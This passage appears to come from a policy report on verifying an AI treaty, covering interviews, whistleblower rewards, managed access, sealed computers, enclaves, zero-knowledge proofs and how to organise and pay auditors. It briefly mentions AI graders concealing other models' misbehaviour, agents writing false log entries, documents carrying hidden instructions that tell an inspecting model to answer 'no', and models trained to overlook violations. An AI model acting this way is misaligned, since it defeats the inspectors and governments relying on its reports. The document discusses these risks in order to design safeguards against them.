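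Interviews can't detect errors like these, because the staff believe what they are saying. Hashing the logs doesn't help if an agent's original entry was false. Inspectors need some records that the agents can't write to, such as copies of network traffic or logs kept by a separate machine, so that they can check a random sample of the agents' own accounts against those records. They should also find out which of the company's reports were written or checked by AI systems. Models often grade other models during training, for example, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a grader might help conceal another model's misbehaviour.

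Inspectors face the same risk with their own tools. METR and Redwood could not have read 1.2 million messages without AI, but this meant that unreliable agents summarised the work of other unreliable agents. If the inspectors' AI came from the company under inspection, a flaw in that company's models could affect both the evidence and the analysis. Treaty inspectors would do better to use models from several developers and have people read a random sample of the original records.

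### Interviewing staff

Staff may know things that no record contains, such as who objected to a release and was overruled. To get honest answers, inspectors need a full list of employees, including contractors and people who have left. They also need the right to choose whom to interview, and to do so without a manager or company lawyer in the room. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may censor themselves when evaluators are present, or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see.

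The inspections of Iraq before the 2003 war are a discouraging precedent. The United Nations Security Council had given inspectors the right to interview Iraqis in private, and even to take them and their families abroad. By early March 2003, the inspectors looking for chemical and biological weapons and missiles had asked 38 people for private interviews, and only 10 had accepted the inspectors' terms. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of banned weapons, so the refusals did not show that it was hiding any. People who live under a frightening government may refuse to talk even if they have nothing to reveal.

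Inspectors would learn more from answers they can check than from an employee's manner or reluctance. They could ask five engineers separately which data centre they used in March and when the job ended. If the engineers agree with each other but not with the compute accounts, something is wrong with the accounts. A company could rehearse a false story with its staff, but the more detailed the story, the more they would all have to remember.

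### Rewarding whistleblowers

A whistleblower can report a secret project without inspectors asking about it. The chance that someone does so depends heavily on how many people know about the project. If each person who knows has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 500 people has a 92 per cent chance of exposure that year, and one with 50 people has a 22 per cent chance. These figures assume that people decide independently. A government that picked loyal staff and told each of them as little as possible could make exposure much less likely.

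Rewards may make staff more likely to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. In 2023 it awarded one person nearly $279 million. A treaty would need another way to fund rewards, because an inspectorate that finds a hidden data centre may never collect a fine. The rewards would also have to be large, since staff at frontier companies can own shares worth millions of dollars and would risk losing them by reporting.

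Whistleblowers probably need safety more than money. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear site at Dimona, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper. Israeli agents lured him to Rome and abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. An engineer who reported a secret Chinese or American AI project to foreign inspectors might face charges of espionage or of stealing trade secrets. The physicist Joseph Rotblat proposed that every member of a nuclear disarmament treaty pass a law giving its citizens the right and the duty to report violations. An AI treaty would need a similar law, and probably also a promise of asylum for the whistleblower's family in case a government ignored the law.

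Company policies give less protection than this. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect staff from retaliation if they raise concerns in good faith. OpenAI also recognises their right to report to government agencies, and opened an anonymous reporting line in April 2024. But the agencies it lists by name are all American, and its own legal, compliance, security and employee relations teams handle reports of possible violations. These channels could work well if a manager broke the rules without the leadership's knowledge, but would be useless if the leadership, or the government behind it, had ordered the violation.

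In an undated review, AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, called OpenAI's whistleblowing policy the most comprehensive public commitment from a frontier company. It found that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements that could cost them their shares if they criticised the company. It dropped this condition after the press reported it. Inspectors could ask to see every company's exit agreements, which would be an easy way to find out whether former staff are free to talk.

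Rewards also attract false reports. An Iraqi engineer known as Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany, told German intelligence that Iraq had biological weapons laboratories on trucks. The United States presented the story to the Security Council in February 2003, and the engineer later admitted inventing it. The number of reports can be a problem even without serious deception. The Securities and Exchange Commission received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people.

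An AI inspectorate could limit such abuse by treating a tip only as a reason to investigate and paying once it has confirmed a violation. It should prioritize details it can check, such as an address, a chip's serial number or the hash of an undeclared model. The treaty should also list the violations that qualify for a reward and require whistleblowers to report them to the inspectorate. Otherwise, an intelligence service could buy a company's secrets and claim the seller was a whistleblower.

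Inspectors may need the same protection as the staff they interview. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators be free to report serious dangers to the authorities without retaliation from the company or their own employer. A government that wanted to preserve the treaty might also press its own inspectors to keep quiet about a violation.

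## Entering private companies without exposing their secrets

To convince a rival state that an AI company is complying with a treaty, inspectors would need largely the same access that a spy would want. The company and its government have three kinds of secret to protect: the model weights, which are the company's product; the methods that let it train a better model than its competitors could on the same chips; and military information, including what the armed forces use its models for and how much of its computing they rent.

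A model's weights are easier to protect from inspectors than a training method is. Nobody can memorise a one-terabyte file of weights, so guards can keep an inspector from leaving with it by searching visitors and controlling the network. A new training method might take three sentences to describe, so an inspector who sees it can remember it. The only sure way to protect a method is to keep inspectors from seeing it, but a company could then hide a violation in whatever they aren't allowed to see.

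### How inspectors enter private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention has handled a similar conflict in private industry since 1997. Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. For example, thiodiglycol is used in ballpoint ink, but a chemist can turn it into mustard gas in one step. Governments therefore require companies to report when they produce or use more than certain amounts of these chemicals. The governments pass the reports to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit a selection of the plants.

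| Type of chemical | Companies report above (per year) | Inspectors may visit above (per year) | Minimum notice | Longest normal visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, such as thiodiglycol | 1 tonne; much less for three very toxic chemicals | 10 tonnes; less for the same three | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
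| Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes; 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

In the years before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year. Its inspectors check that a plant matches its declaration and isn't making nerve agents or other banned chemicals. They can do this without knowing the recipe for the plant's product.

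The convention also sets rules for managed access, which lets a site hide irrelevant information while still demonstrating compliance. In a challenge inspection, the hosts may remove confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They can have the inspectors choose a number of buildings at random instead of opening all of them. They can also limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present. The OPCW's instruments have a mode for this, in which the software compares each sample with a library of relevant chemicals and displays only the matches, so a company's secret new compound would not appear. In return, the hosts must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything they hid is unrelated to a violation.

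Inspectors of AI companies could use similar rules. A company might withhold the settings that make its training efficient but show how many operations a training run took, or it might let inspectors pick 50 training jobs at random from a list of thousands.

Governments tested the chemical treaty's inspection rules before agreeing to them. Around 1990, more than a dozen countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, held trial inspections at their own chemical plants, and Britain practised challenge inspections at military sites. The trials showed companies what an inspection would involve, and the American chemical industry's trade association later lobbied for the treaty. The embedded assessments of 2026 could serve as similar trials for AI, but the companies chose the assessors. A better trial would use a team acting as a hostile government, and the company's security staff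 would then try to work out what the team had learned.

In 1998, Congress passed a law to carry out the convention. American officials first ask a plant's owner to consent to an inspection. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, they can get an administrative warrant from a judge. A challenge inspection without consent needs a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause, meaning evidence that makes a violation likely, so an accusing government might have to show an American court its secret intelligence. The law lets companies claim damages if an inspector leaks their secrets. It also lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives the accused state no right to refuse. Other members could cite that exception to justify their own.

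### The biological weapons protocol that the United States rejected

Negotiators then tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In the spring of 2001, after more than six years of talks, their chairman, Tibor Tóth, circulated a complete draft protocol. The draft would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and factories. Inspectors would have visited some of them at random, on two weeks' notice, and the hosts would have decided how much to show. Inspectors would also have asked about doubtful declarations and investigated suspected violations.

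The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and said no changes to the text would make it acceptable. American officials argued that the visits would put biodefence work and trade secrets at risk without catching violators, since the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. Drug companies had particular reason to worry because a firm's most valuable possession might be one strain of microbe, and a visitor could carry a few cells away on a sleeve and grow more.

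Supporters of the decision say that without it, honest companies would have lost secrets while dishonest governments appeared to comply. The history of Biopreparat supports them, because visitors with two weeks' notice would probably have seen a working pharmaceutical plant.

Critics reply that managed access was already protecting secrets in chemical plants, and that American negotiators had pressed for weaker visits and then complained that they were weak. They also suspect that the government had its own work to hide. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the United States had secretly built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial parts, to see whether terrorists could do it. Officials said the project was defensive and legal.

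The objection about detection seems stronger than the one about trade secrets, because a host who decides what visitors see can protect a strain fairly well. But the two objections were hard to answer together, because giving inspectors more access to detect violations would also have put more secrets at risk. Negotiators of an AI treaty face the same problem unless inspectors can confirm a fact without seeing the evidence for it, which most of the technical methods below aim to make possible.

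### The powers an AI treaty would need in national law

Outside testing of AI models still depends largely on the company's consent. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It says companies pledged in the accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a pledge like this doesn't give anyone the right to enter a company.

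A treaty binds governments, so each one would have to pass laws that bind its companies. These laws would need to provide at least:

- **A duty to declare and admit.** It should cover AI developers, cloud companies and the landlords of data centres, who may have the only keys to the building.
- **Warrants for surprise visits.** The US Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if an owner refuses entry, but that a neutral plan for choosing workplaces can justify one without evidence of a violation. A daily random draw might qualify. Inspectors should get the warrant before they arrive, so that a refusal doesn't give the company time to hide things.
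- **Exceptions to secrecy laws.** American export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval.
- **Penalties and compensation.** An inspector who sells a secret should face prosecution at home, and the company needs someone it can sue.
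- **A procedure for military work.** The host could cover it, but would have to show by another method how much computing it used.

A general national-security veto over inspections, like the one in the American chemical weapons law, would defeat an AAL-4 audit. A government could invoke it for nearly every frontier data centre, and a cheating government would use it to keep inspectors away from the violation.

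### Information barriers

Nuclear scientists have worked on an extreme version of this problem. Radiation from a warhead reveals details of its design, so the owner can't let foreign inspectors measure it. But without a measurement, the inspectors can't distinguish a warhead from a dummy. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed an information barrier, which is a shielded box containing a detector and a simple computer. The computer checks whether the object contains plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether there is more than an agreed amount. It then turns on a green or red light, and no other information leaves the box.

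A later method avoids recording the secret. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed using detectors in which neutrons leave countable bubbles. If a beam of neutrons through a genuine warhead would add 700 bubbles to one detector, the owner secretly loads it with 300 beforehand, so the total should be 1,000. The owner loads each of the other detectors with the number that should bring its total to 1,000 too. An inspector who sees 1,000 everywhere learns nothing about the design. If a fake adds only 500 bubbles to the first detector, the total there is 800. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is about 32, so a shortfall of 200 is very unlikely to be chance.

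The owner could cheat by loading 500 bubbles to match the fake. The inspectors therefore use two sets of detectors and two objects, one of them a warhead they trust, perhaps because they picked it from a deployed missile themselves. They decide at random which set goes with which object. The wrongly loaded set has an even chance of ending up with the real warhead, where the total would be 1,200. After ten such tests, a cheat has less than a one in a thousand chance of escaping detection.

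For AI, a sealed computer could hold a company's weights and training records, run an agreed test and report only "pass" or "fail". Each yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, and a one-terabyte model contains 8 × 10¹² bits, so inspectors could never reconstruct it this way. Some methods, such as the value of a single setting, are much easier to extract. If an inspector can ask whether the setting is above *x*, and choose each *x* after seeing the last answer, every question can halve the remaining range. Twenty questions would locate the setting to within a millionth of the original range. The two sides should therefore agree on the questions in advance and limit their number.

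Both sides also have to trust the box. The owner fears that it secretly stores the measurement, while the inspectors fear that a hidden switch can turn on the green light. One remedy is to build several identical boxes and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take home and dismantle. The owner keeps the used one because it has been exposed to the secret. This approach is practical for a radiation counter but much less so for the machines that run a frontier model. No treaty has yet used an information barrier on a warhead.

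### Secure rooms and jointly guarded computers

The simplest way to show inspectors a secret is to let them read it in a secure room without taking copies away. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material to only part of an audit team, on site, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The company provides a computer with no network connection. Inspectors leave their phones outside, and both sides review any notes before they leave the room. The notes might confirm that the training code contains no forbidden step, but not include the code itself. This protects files well, but it does little to protect methods because inspectors remember what they read. A non-disclosure agreement offers little protection if an inspector works for a rival government that can reward the disclosure and refuse to extradite anyone.

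Computers can do more of the reading. Baker and colleagues propose trusted clusters, small groups of machines that both sides can physically secure. Guards from both countries would watch the building, and neither country could open it alone. The company would bring in encrypted records, the machines would rerun the selected segments, and a device approved by both sides would release only the results. Metal shielding and a separate power supply would make it harder to send signals out. Afterwards, both sides would watch technicians wipe or destroy the disks.

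In the earlier example, a "small" cluster needed 2,200 H100-class chips to check 2.3 per cent of a run of 10²⁶ operations within a month. With cooling, the chips would draw about 3 megawatts. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the field's unsolved problems. The two sides would also have to examine each machine for transmitters and sabotage before installing it.

A cluster that holds secrets from several companies would attract thieves, as would the inspectors' own offices. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole its access key for public models in March 2026, and that a second group systematically probed its public-facing systems in May. The second group also tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on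 security. A treaty inspectorate should expect more capable attackers, including countries outside the agreement. The companies' secrets would be safer if inspectors never took files back to their own offices.

### Secure enclaves and private computation

A secure enclave is an isolated area of a processor, designed to keep the data inside it hidden from outsiders. Suppose a company has a secret model and an inspector has a secret list of questions about biological weapons. The questions need protection too, because they may contain dangerous information, and a company that knew them could train its model to fail them. Each side first checks the enclave's attestation to confirm that it is running only the agreed program. The company then encrypts its model's weights, and the inspector encrypts the questions, so that only the enclave can read them. The program runs the questions through the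 model, grades the answers and releases a score.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested this arrangement with Anthropic and the UK's AI institute. The arrangement is meant to let an evaluator test a model without seeing it or showing the test questions to the model's owner. The trial used a small public model in place of a secret one, so it showed that the procedure could work but not that it would resist an attack by a state.

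Even an enclave that works perfectly reveals the score, and often the size of the files and how long the test took. An evaluator who can choose the program might write one that hides pieces of the weights in the score, so the company has to read the code first. Both sides also have to trust whoever made the processor and holds its keys, which is easier for a British institute testing an American company's model than for rival governments.

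Secret sharing avoids dependence on a single machine. Suppose three companies have to show that they own no more than a million chips between them, without revealing their individual totals. A company with 400,000 chips could split that number into 900,000, −650,000 and 150,000, keep one piece and give one to each of the others. The other two do the same. Each company adds up the three pieces it now holds and publishes the sum, and the three sums add up to the total number of chips. The pieces look random, so no company learns another's figure. But two companies that cooperate can subtract their own figures from the total to find the third, and the method can't detect a company that lied about its chips.

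More elaborate versions, called secure multi-party computation, can run a whole AI model this way. Homomorphic encryption lets one computer calculate on data that it can't decrypt. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes two protocols that use such privacy methods to also check that a provider ran the model properly. The protocols suit parties who already use these methods for privacy, and one gives a stronger guarantee than the other.

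### Zero-knowledge proofs and their cost

A zero-knowledge proof keeps a company's inputs secret, and checking one can take much less computation than repeating the calculation. Suppose a company says that multiplying two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives a third table, *C*. If each table has 10,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes 10¹² multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column of numbers, *r*, and compare *A* × (*B* × *r*) with *C* × *r*. This takes about 3 × 10⁸ multiplications, and if any entry in *C* is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ.

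Language models mostly do this kind of multiplication. The simple version of the check lets the checker see the tables, so a zero-knowledge system adds two steps to keep them secret. The company first commits to its tables, much as it would by handing over a hash. It then answers random challenges about them, mixing in random numbers that hide the values but still let the check work.

These proofs began to require much less computation in 2026. Earlier systems needed hundreds of seconds per request for models with billions of weights, according to Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), who propose checking a sample of the calculation instead of proving all of it. In November, Anthropic and researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare released FlashProve, which proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights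 and uses about 17 billion of them for each token (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

One H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second, so a request of 1,024 tokens takes about nine seconds. The proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary server can check it in 17 seconds. Preparing the model takes 39 minutes, and one preparation covers about 16 million requests. Proving takes about 72 times as much work per chip as running the model, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. A company that used 10,000 chips to answer customers would need about 720,000 more to prove every answer. But inspectors could instead ask for proofs of only the random sample of about 3,000 requests described earlier. If each request were 1,024 tokens long, one H100 could prove the whole sample in under eight hours.

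At that price, cost is no longer a good reason to leave proofs out of a treaty, at least for models in use. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that they could help verify rules for pacing AI development. An inspector would still have to trust the software. The FlashProve team used a proof assistant to prove the protocol sound, but it does not guarantee that its paper, the formal protocol and the running code match, so somebody has to compare them by hand. The team also designed the system for customers, who already know their question and the model's reply. Inspectors who sample other people's conversations would need a version that also hides the questions and replies.

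Proofs of training are less developed. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that rules based on training compute rely on companies' own reports because no technical means of verifying training exists. They argue that zero-knowledge methods could provide one.

### AI systems that read the secrets

None of these methods can easily establish whether, for example, anyone warned managers that the safety test was flawed, because somebody has to read the emails to find out. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly.

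Under a treaty, the two governments would first agree on a model and a list of questions. Technicians would load the model onto a jointly guarded cluster, and the company would add its emails, code and records. The model could answer each question only with "yes", "no" or "unclear", because an explanation could include secrets or carry a hidden message. The technicians would then erase everything, including the model's working data, so the model, unlike a human inspector, would have no memory of the files.

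A dishonest company could hide instructions in its documents telling the model to answer "no", or leave out damaging emails. If the company's own country developed the model, somebody could have trained it to overlook certain violations. Each government could bring its own model and compare the answers, but it would then have to expose that model to the other side's technicians. Inspectors could also measure the error rate by planting invented violations among the files. If the model found 95 out of 100, they would have some idea of how many real ones it might miss, although a real conspirator would probably write more carefully.

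False alarms would gradually undermine the secrecy that the arrangement is meant to protect. If a model reads a million documents and wrongly flags one in a thousand, people have to look at 1,000 innocent documents, which may contain the company's secrets. AI readers are therefore more useful for deciding where human inspectors should look than for giving a final verdict.

### What METR saw at Anthropic and readers could not

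METR's study of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic is the largest recent test of how far readers will trust an auditor who can't show the evidence. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

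For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say when it had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable.

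The auditors' access corrected the public record. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. METR also read a private version, which was less definite, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The private version described a factor above 2 as plausible, and METR calculated from its figures that one indicator implied 1.97. An outsider with only the public report could not have known that the figure was so close to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

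Readers still can't check METR's main conclusion. The British parliamentary committee that covers business and science asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent the company from sharing it confidentially, and asked for a copy by 11 December. In the United States, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supported a proposal that Congress subpoena the evidence.

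The Chinese government would be in a worse position than the British committee. METR is an American organisation, and the details most useful for checking its work are also those most useful to a Chinese developer. China could reasonably accept METR's word that Anthropic had removed something, since admitting this helps neither METR nor Anthropic. It would have no such reason to accept the estimate of twice the earlier speed. If a treaty limited the pace of research, the Chinese or American government might suspect that the other country's auditors had understated it.

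An information barrier could help with part of this. Anthropic could put its test scores into a sealed computer that reports only whether progress since October 2025 has been more than, say, 1.5 times as fast as before. The two governments would first have to agree on the formula. METR's main analysis of the scores gave 1.9, but other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Whether the computer reported "yes" or "no" would therefore depend on a choice that experts haven't settled. A formula also can't replace the interviews and internal evidence that METR relied on, and METR says the internal evidence had several plausible interpretations.

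For questions of judgement, a foreign government would probably insist on having its own experts in the room, and the company would have to accept that they might remember what they saw. Negotiators can reduce the number of such questions by writing rules about things a sealed computer can measure, such as the operations used in a training run. Methods also lose their value as competitors catch up, so an auditor could publish the hash of its full report today and release the report in three years. That would be too late to stop a violation, but the auditor would have a strong reason to describe the evidence honestly now if it knew the other government would eventually read it.

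## Choosing, paying and supervising the inspectors

The law usually protects people who rely on a domestic audit. If an American accounting firm signs a false report, investors can sue it and the authorities can take away its licence. Under a treaty, the government that could punish a dishonest auditor may be the one that wants the auditor to lie. The law might also prevent an honest auditor from reporting a violation. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work. American investigators can demand certain records in national security cases and forbid whoever supplies them from disclosing the demand.

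Each government would most readily believe inspectors it had chosen itself. Other countries would have less reason to believe them, because a rival's inspectors might exaggerate. In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger, and within weeks the agency found that they were forgeries. An AI treaty needs inspectors whom the two main parties trust and findings that the rest of the world can accept, but the same inspectors may not be able to meet both needs.

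Under IAEA agreements, the host state can also influence who inspects it, because it may reject individual inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several, including about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. An AI treaty could give each host a fixed number of refusals and require the host to use them before it knows who will inspect which company.

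### Four ways to organise inspections

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to audit AI companies under a supervisory body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The AI body would set standards, license auditors and withdraw licences. It could also check an audit by having another auditor repeat it with the same access. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members, so that no single government controls it.

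For more than a decade, Beijing stopped the PCAOB from inspecting Chinese audit firms, citing state secrets and sovereignty. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would force Chinese companies off American stock exchanges if Beijing kept blocking inspections. The two countries reached an agreement in August 2022, and more than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, where they chose audit files themselves and interviewed the auditors. That December the board said it had obtained complete access for the first time. Beijing will evidently let Americans check Chinese auditors if the penalty for refusing is severe enough. But those files concerned company accounts, which are much less sensitive than the contents of a data centre.

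National institutes could instead inspect each other's companies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that comes close to this. Developers that used more than a certain amount of training compute would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

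This would be quicker than starting from nothing, because many of the institutes already exist. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that Britain's institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, though its American counterpart had far less. In June a House committee approved a bill to give the American centre a legal basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But the existing network of institutes has ten members, including the United States and several of its allies but not China, so China would be unlikely to accept an order to pause from it.

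In a joint team, two states send inspectors to the same sites. Argentina and Brazil have done something similar since 1991. Both had run secret programmes to enrich uranium, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They created a joint agency, ABACC, in which Brazilians inspect Argentine sites and Argentines inspect Brazilian ones. Most of the inspectors come from nuclear institutions in their own country and work for ABACC part-time, so they understand the facilities they inspect. The IAEA inspects the sites too, which reassures other countries that the two neighbours aren't agreeing to ignore each other's violations. However, ABACC followed several years of improving relations, which the United States and China can't count on.

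An international agency would in principle answer to neither government, but it would have to find experts somewhere. UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s, borrowed many of them from national governments. In 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The United Nations replaced UNSCOM with a body that hired its staff directly. An AI agency that did the same would have to compete with some of the highest salaries in the world.

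Agencies also take time to create. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, and its inspectorate opened in 1997. Robert Trager and others suggested a lighter arrangement in 2023, in which an international body would certify each country's AI regulators instead of inspecting the companies. The United Nations' aviation agency checks national aviation authorities in a similar way. Certification might work if some regulators are weak, but it would fail if a state deliberately deceived the certifiers.

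Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would allow only an international laboratory to train models using more than 10²³ or 10²⁴ operations. The laboratory's members could watch the work from inside, but somebody would still have to check that no one was training such models elsewhere.

The table gives rough judgements based on these precedents.

| | Independence | Expertise | Access | Speed |
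|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Private auditors under a supervisory body** | Weak if the host's government licenses them; better if several governments control the supervisor | Best at first, since they can hire specialists quickly | Depends on contracts and national law; military work is difficult | Months |
| **National institutes inspecting each other's companies** | Independent of the host, but loyal to a rival | Good in Britain, uneven elsewhere | Hosts will fear spying | A year or two after an agreement |
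| **Joint teams of two states** | Each government trusts its own half | Depends on whom the two states can spare | Reciprocal, so each side risks its own access by refusing | A year or two after an agreement |
| **International agency** | Most credible to other countries, but large funders can put pressure on it | Weak at first | The treaty can guarantee it | About four years |

Joint teams look like the best choice for a first agreement between the United States and China, because each government would receive evidence from its own people and there are few enough companies for two states to cover. Private specialists could work for either side of the team. A small international secretariat could keep sealed copies of the evidence, so that other countries would not have to take sides if the two governments accused each other.

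### Several teams with no shared dependencies

AAL-4 calls for several separately chosen teams that share no dependencies. Suppose each of three teams has a 20 per cent chance of missing a certain violation. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. If they all rely on the same log, and there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody has altered it to hide the violation, the chance that all three miss it rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008, or about 5.8 per cent. Adding more teams that use the same log cannot bring this below 5 per cent, but giving one team a different source of evidence might.

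Besides a log, teams may share an AI model for reading documents, a cloud company that rents them computers or a donor. An official who chooses all the teams is also a shared dependency. A treaty could have each government choose one team and an international body choose a third. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues have to assume that at least one auditor is honest and competent. A government that picks one of the teams has more control over whether this is true.

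Separate teams can make the same mistakes. In an experiment published in 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students independently write 27 versions of the same program, and ran each version on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases much more often than chance would explain, partly because some cases were hard for everyone. Audit teams trained in the same few organisations would probably have similar blind spots, so they should differ in their methods as well as their members.

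More teams also mean more people who could leak a company's secrets. If each inspector has a 1 per cent chance of leaking something in a year, a team of 20 has an 18 per cent chance of at least one leak, and three such teams have a 45 per cent chance. A treaty could divide the most sensitive files among the teams, but then fewer people would check each file. The better compromise is probably to have every team check the claims the treaty most depends on, such as the compute accounts, and to divide the rest among them.

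### The Gujarat experiment on paying auditors

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to please them. The best experimental evidence on how to change this comes from audits of factory pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and reported the plant's pollution readings to the regulator.

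Auditors had to requalify every two years, could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Despite these seemingly strict rules, plants could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300. That was often less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors had evidently not taken them all.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half of them kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

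- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they tied the auditors' pay to how well their readings matched the engineers' repeat readings.

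Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. Many of the invented readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than one near zero. The changes reduced false passes by 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the incentives made the difference rather than better auditors. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and fell most at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

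The researchers introduced all four changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. The general finding, that auditors respond to who hires them and who checks their work, probably applies to AI companies, though parts of the method are harder to transfer.

Random checks deter an auditor who files many reports. An auditor in Gujarat who falsified 15 readings had a 96 per cent chance of a repeat visit to check at least one of them. At the same rate, an AI auditor who files two reports a year would have only a 36 per cent chance of being rechecked that year. A treaty should therefore require a second team to repeat some of the work behind every report.

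The engineers in Gujarat could put an instrument in the same chimney and get a comparable number. A second AI team can similarly recount chips, recompute hashes or rerun training segments, but two honest teams might disagree about whether managers took a warning seriously. If auditors' pay depended on agreeing about such questions, they would be encouraged to guess what their colleagues will say.

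Random assignment needs a large pool of auditors, because a company could easily befriend or bribe all of them if only a few firms were qualified. It also needs an organiser everyone accepts. The Gujarat regulator wanted accurate readings, but a government helping its company cheat would want to control the draw and the fund. The two sides could draw auditors' names with the same coin-flip protocol they use to choose training segments.

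### What an AAL-4 audit would cost

Brundage and colleagues give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty". Their figure of several million dollars a year for AAL-4 looks too low once the technical checks are included. The table uses the earlier price of $30,000 for an H100 and assumes a rental price of $2 an hour.

| | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 audit | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 audit | $1 million or more |
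| AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit | Several million dollars a year |
| Rerunning 2.3 per cent of a run of 10²⁶ operations on 2,200 chips | $3 million |
| A year of computing at the rate investigators used it at OpenAI in July 2026 | $24 million |
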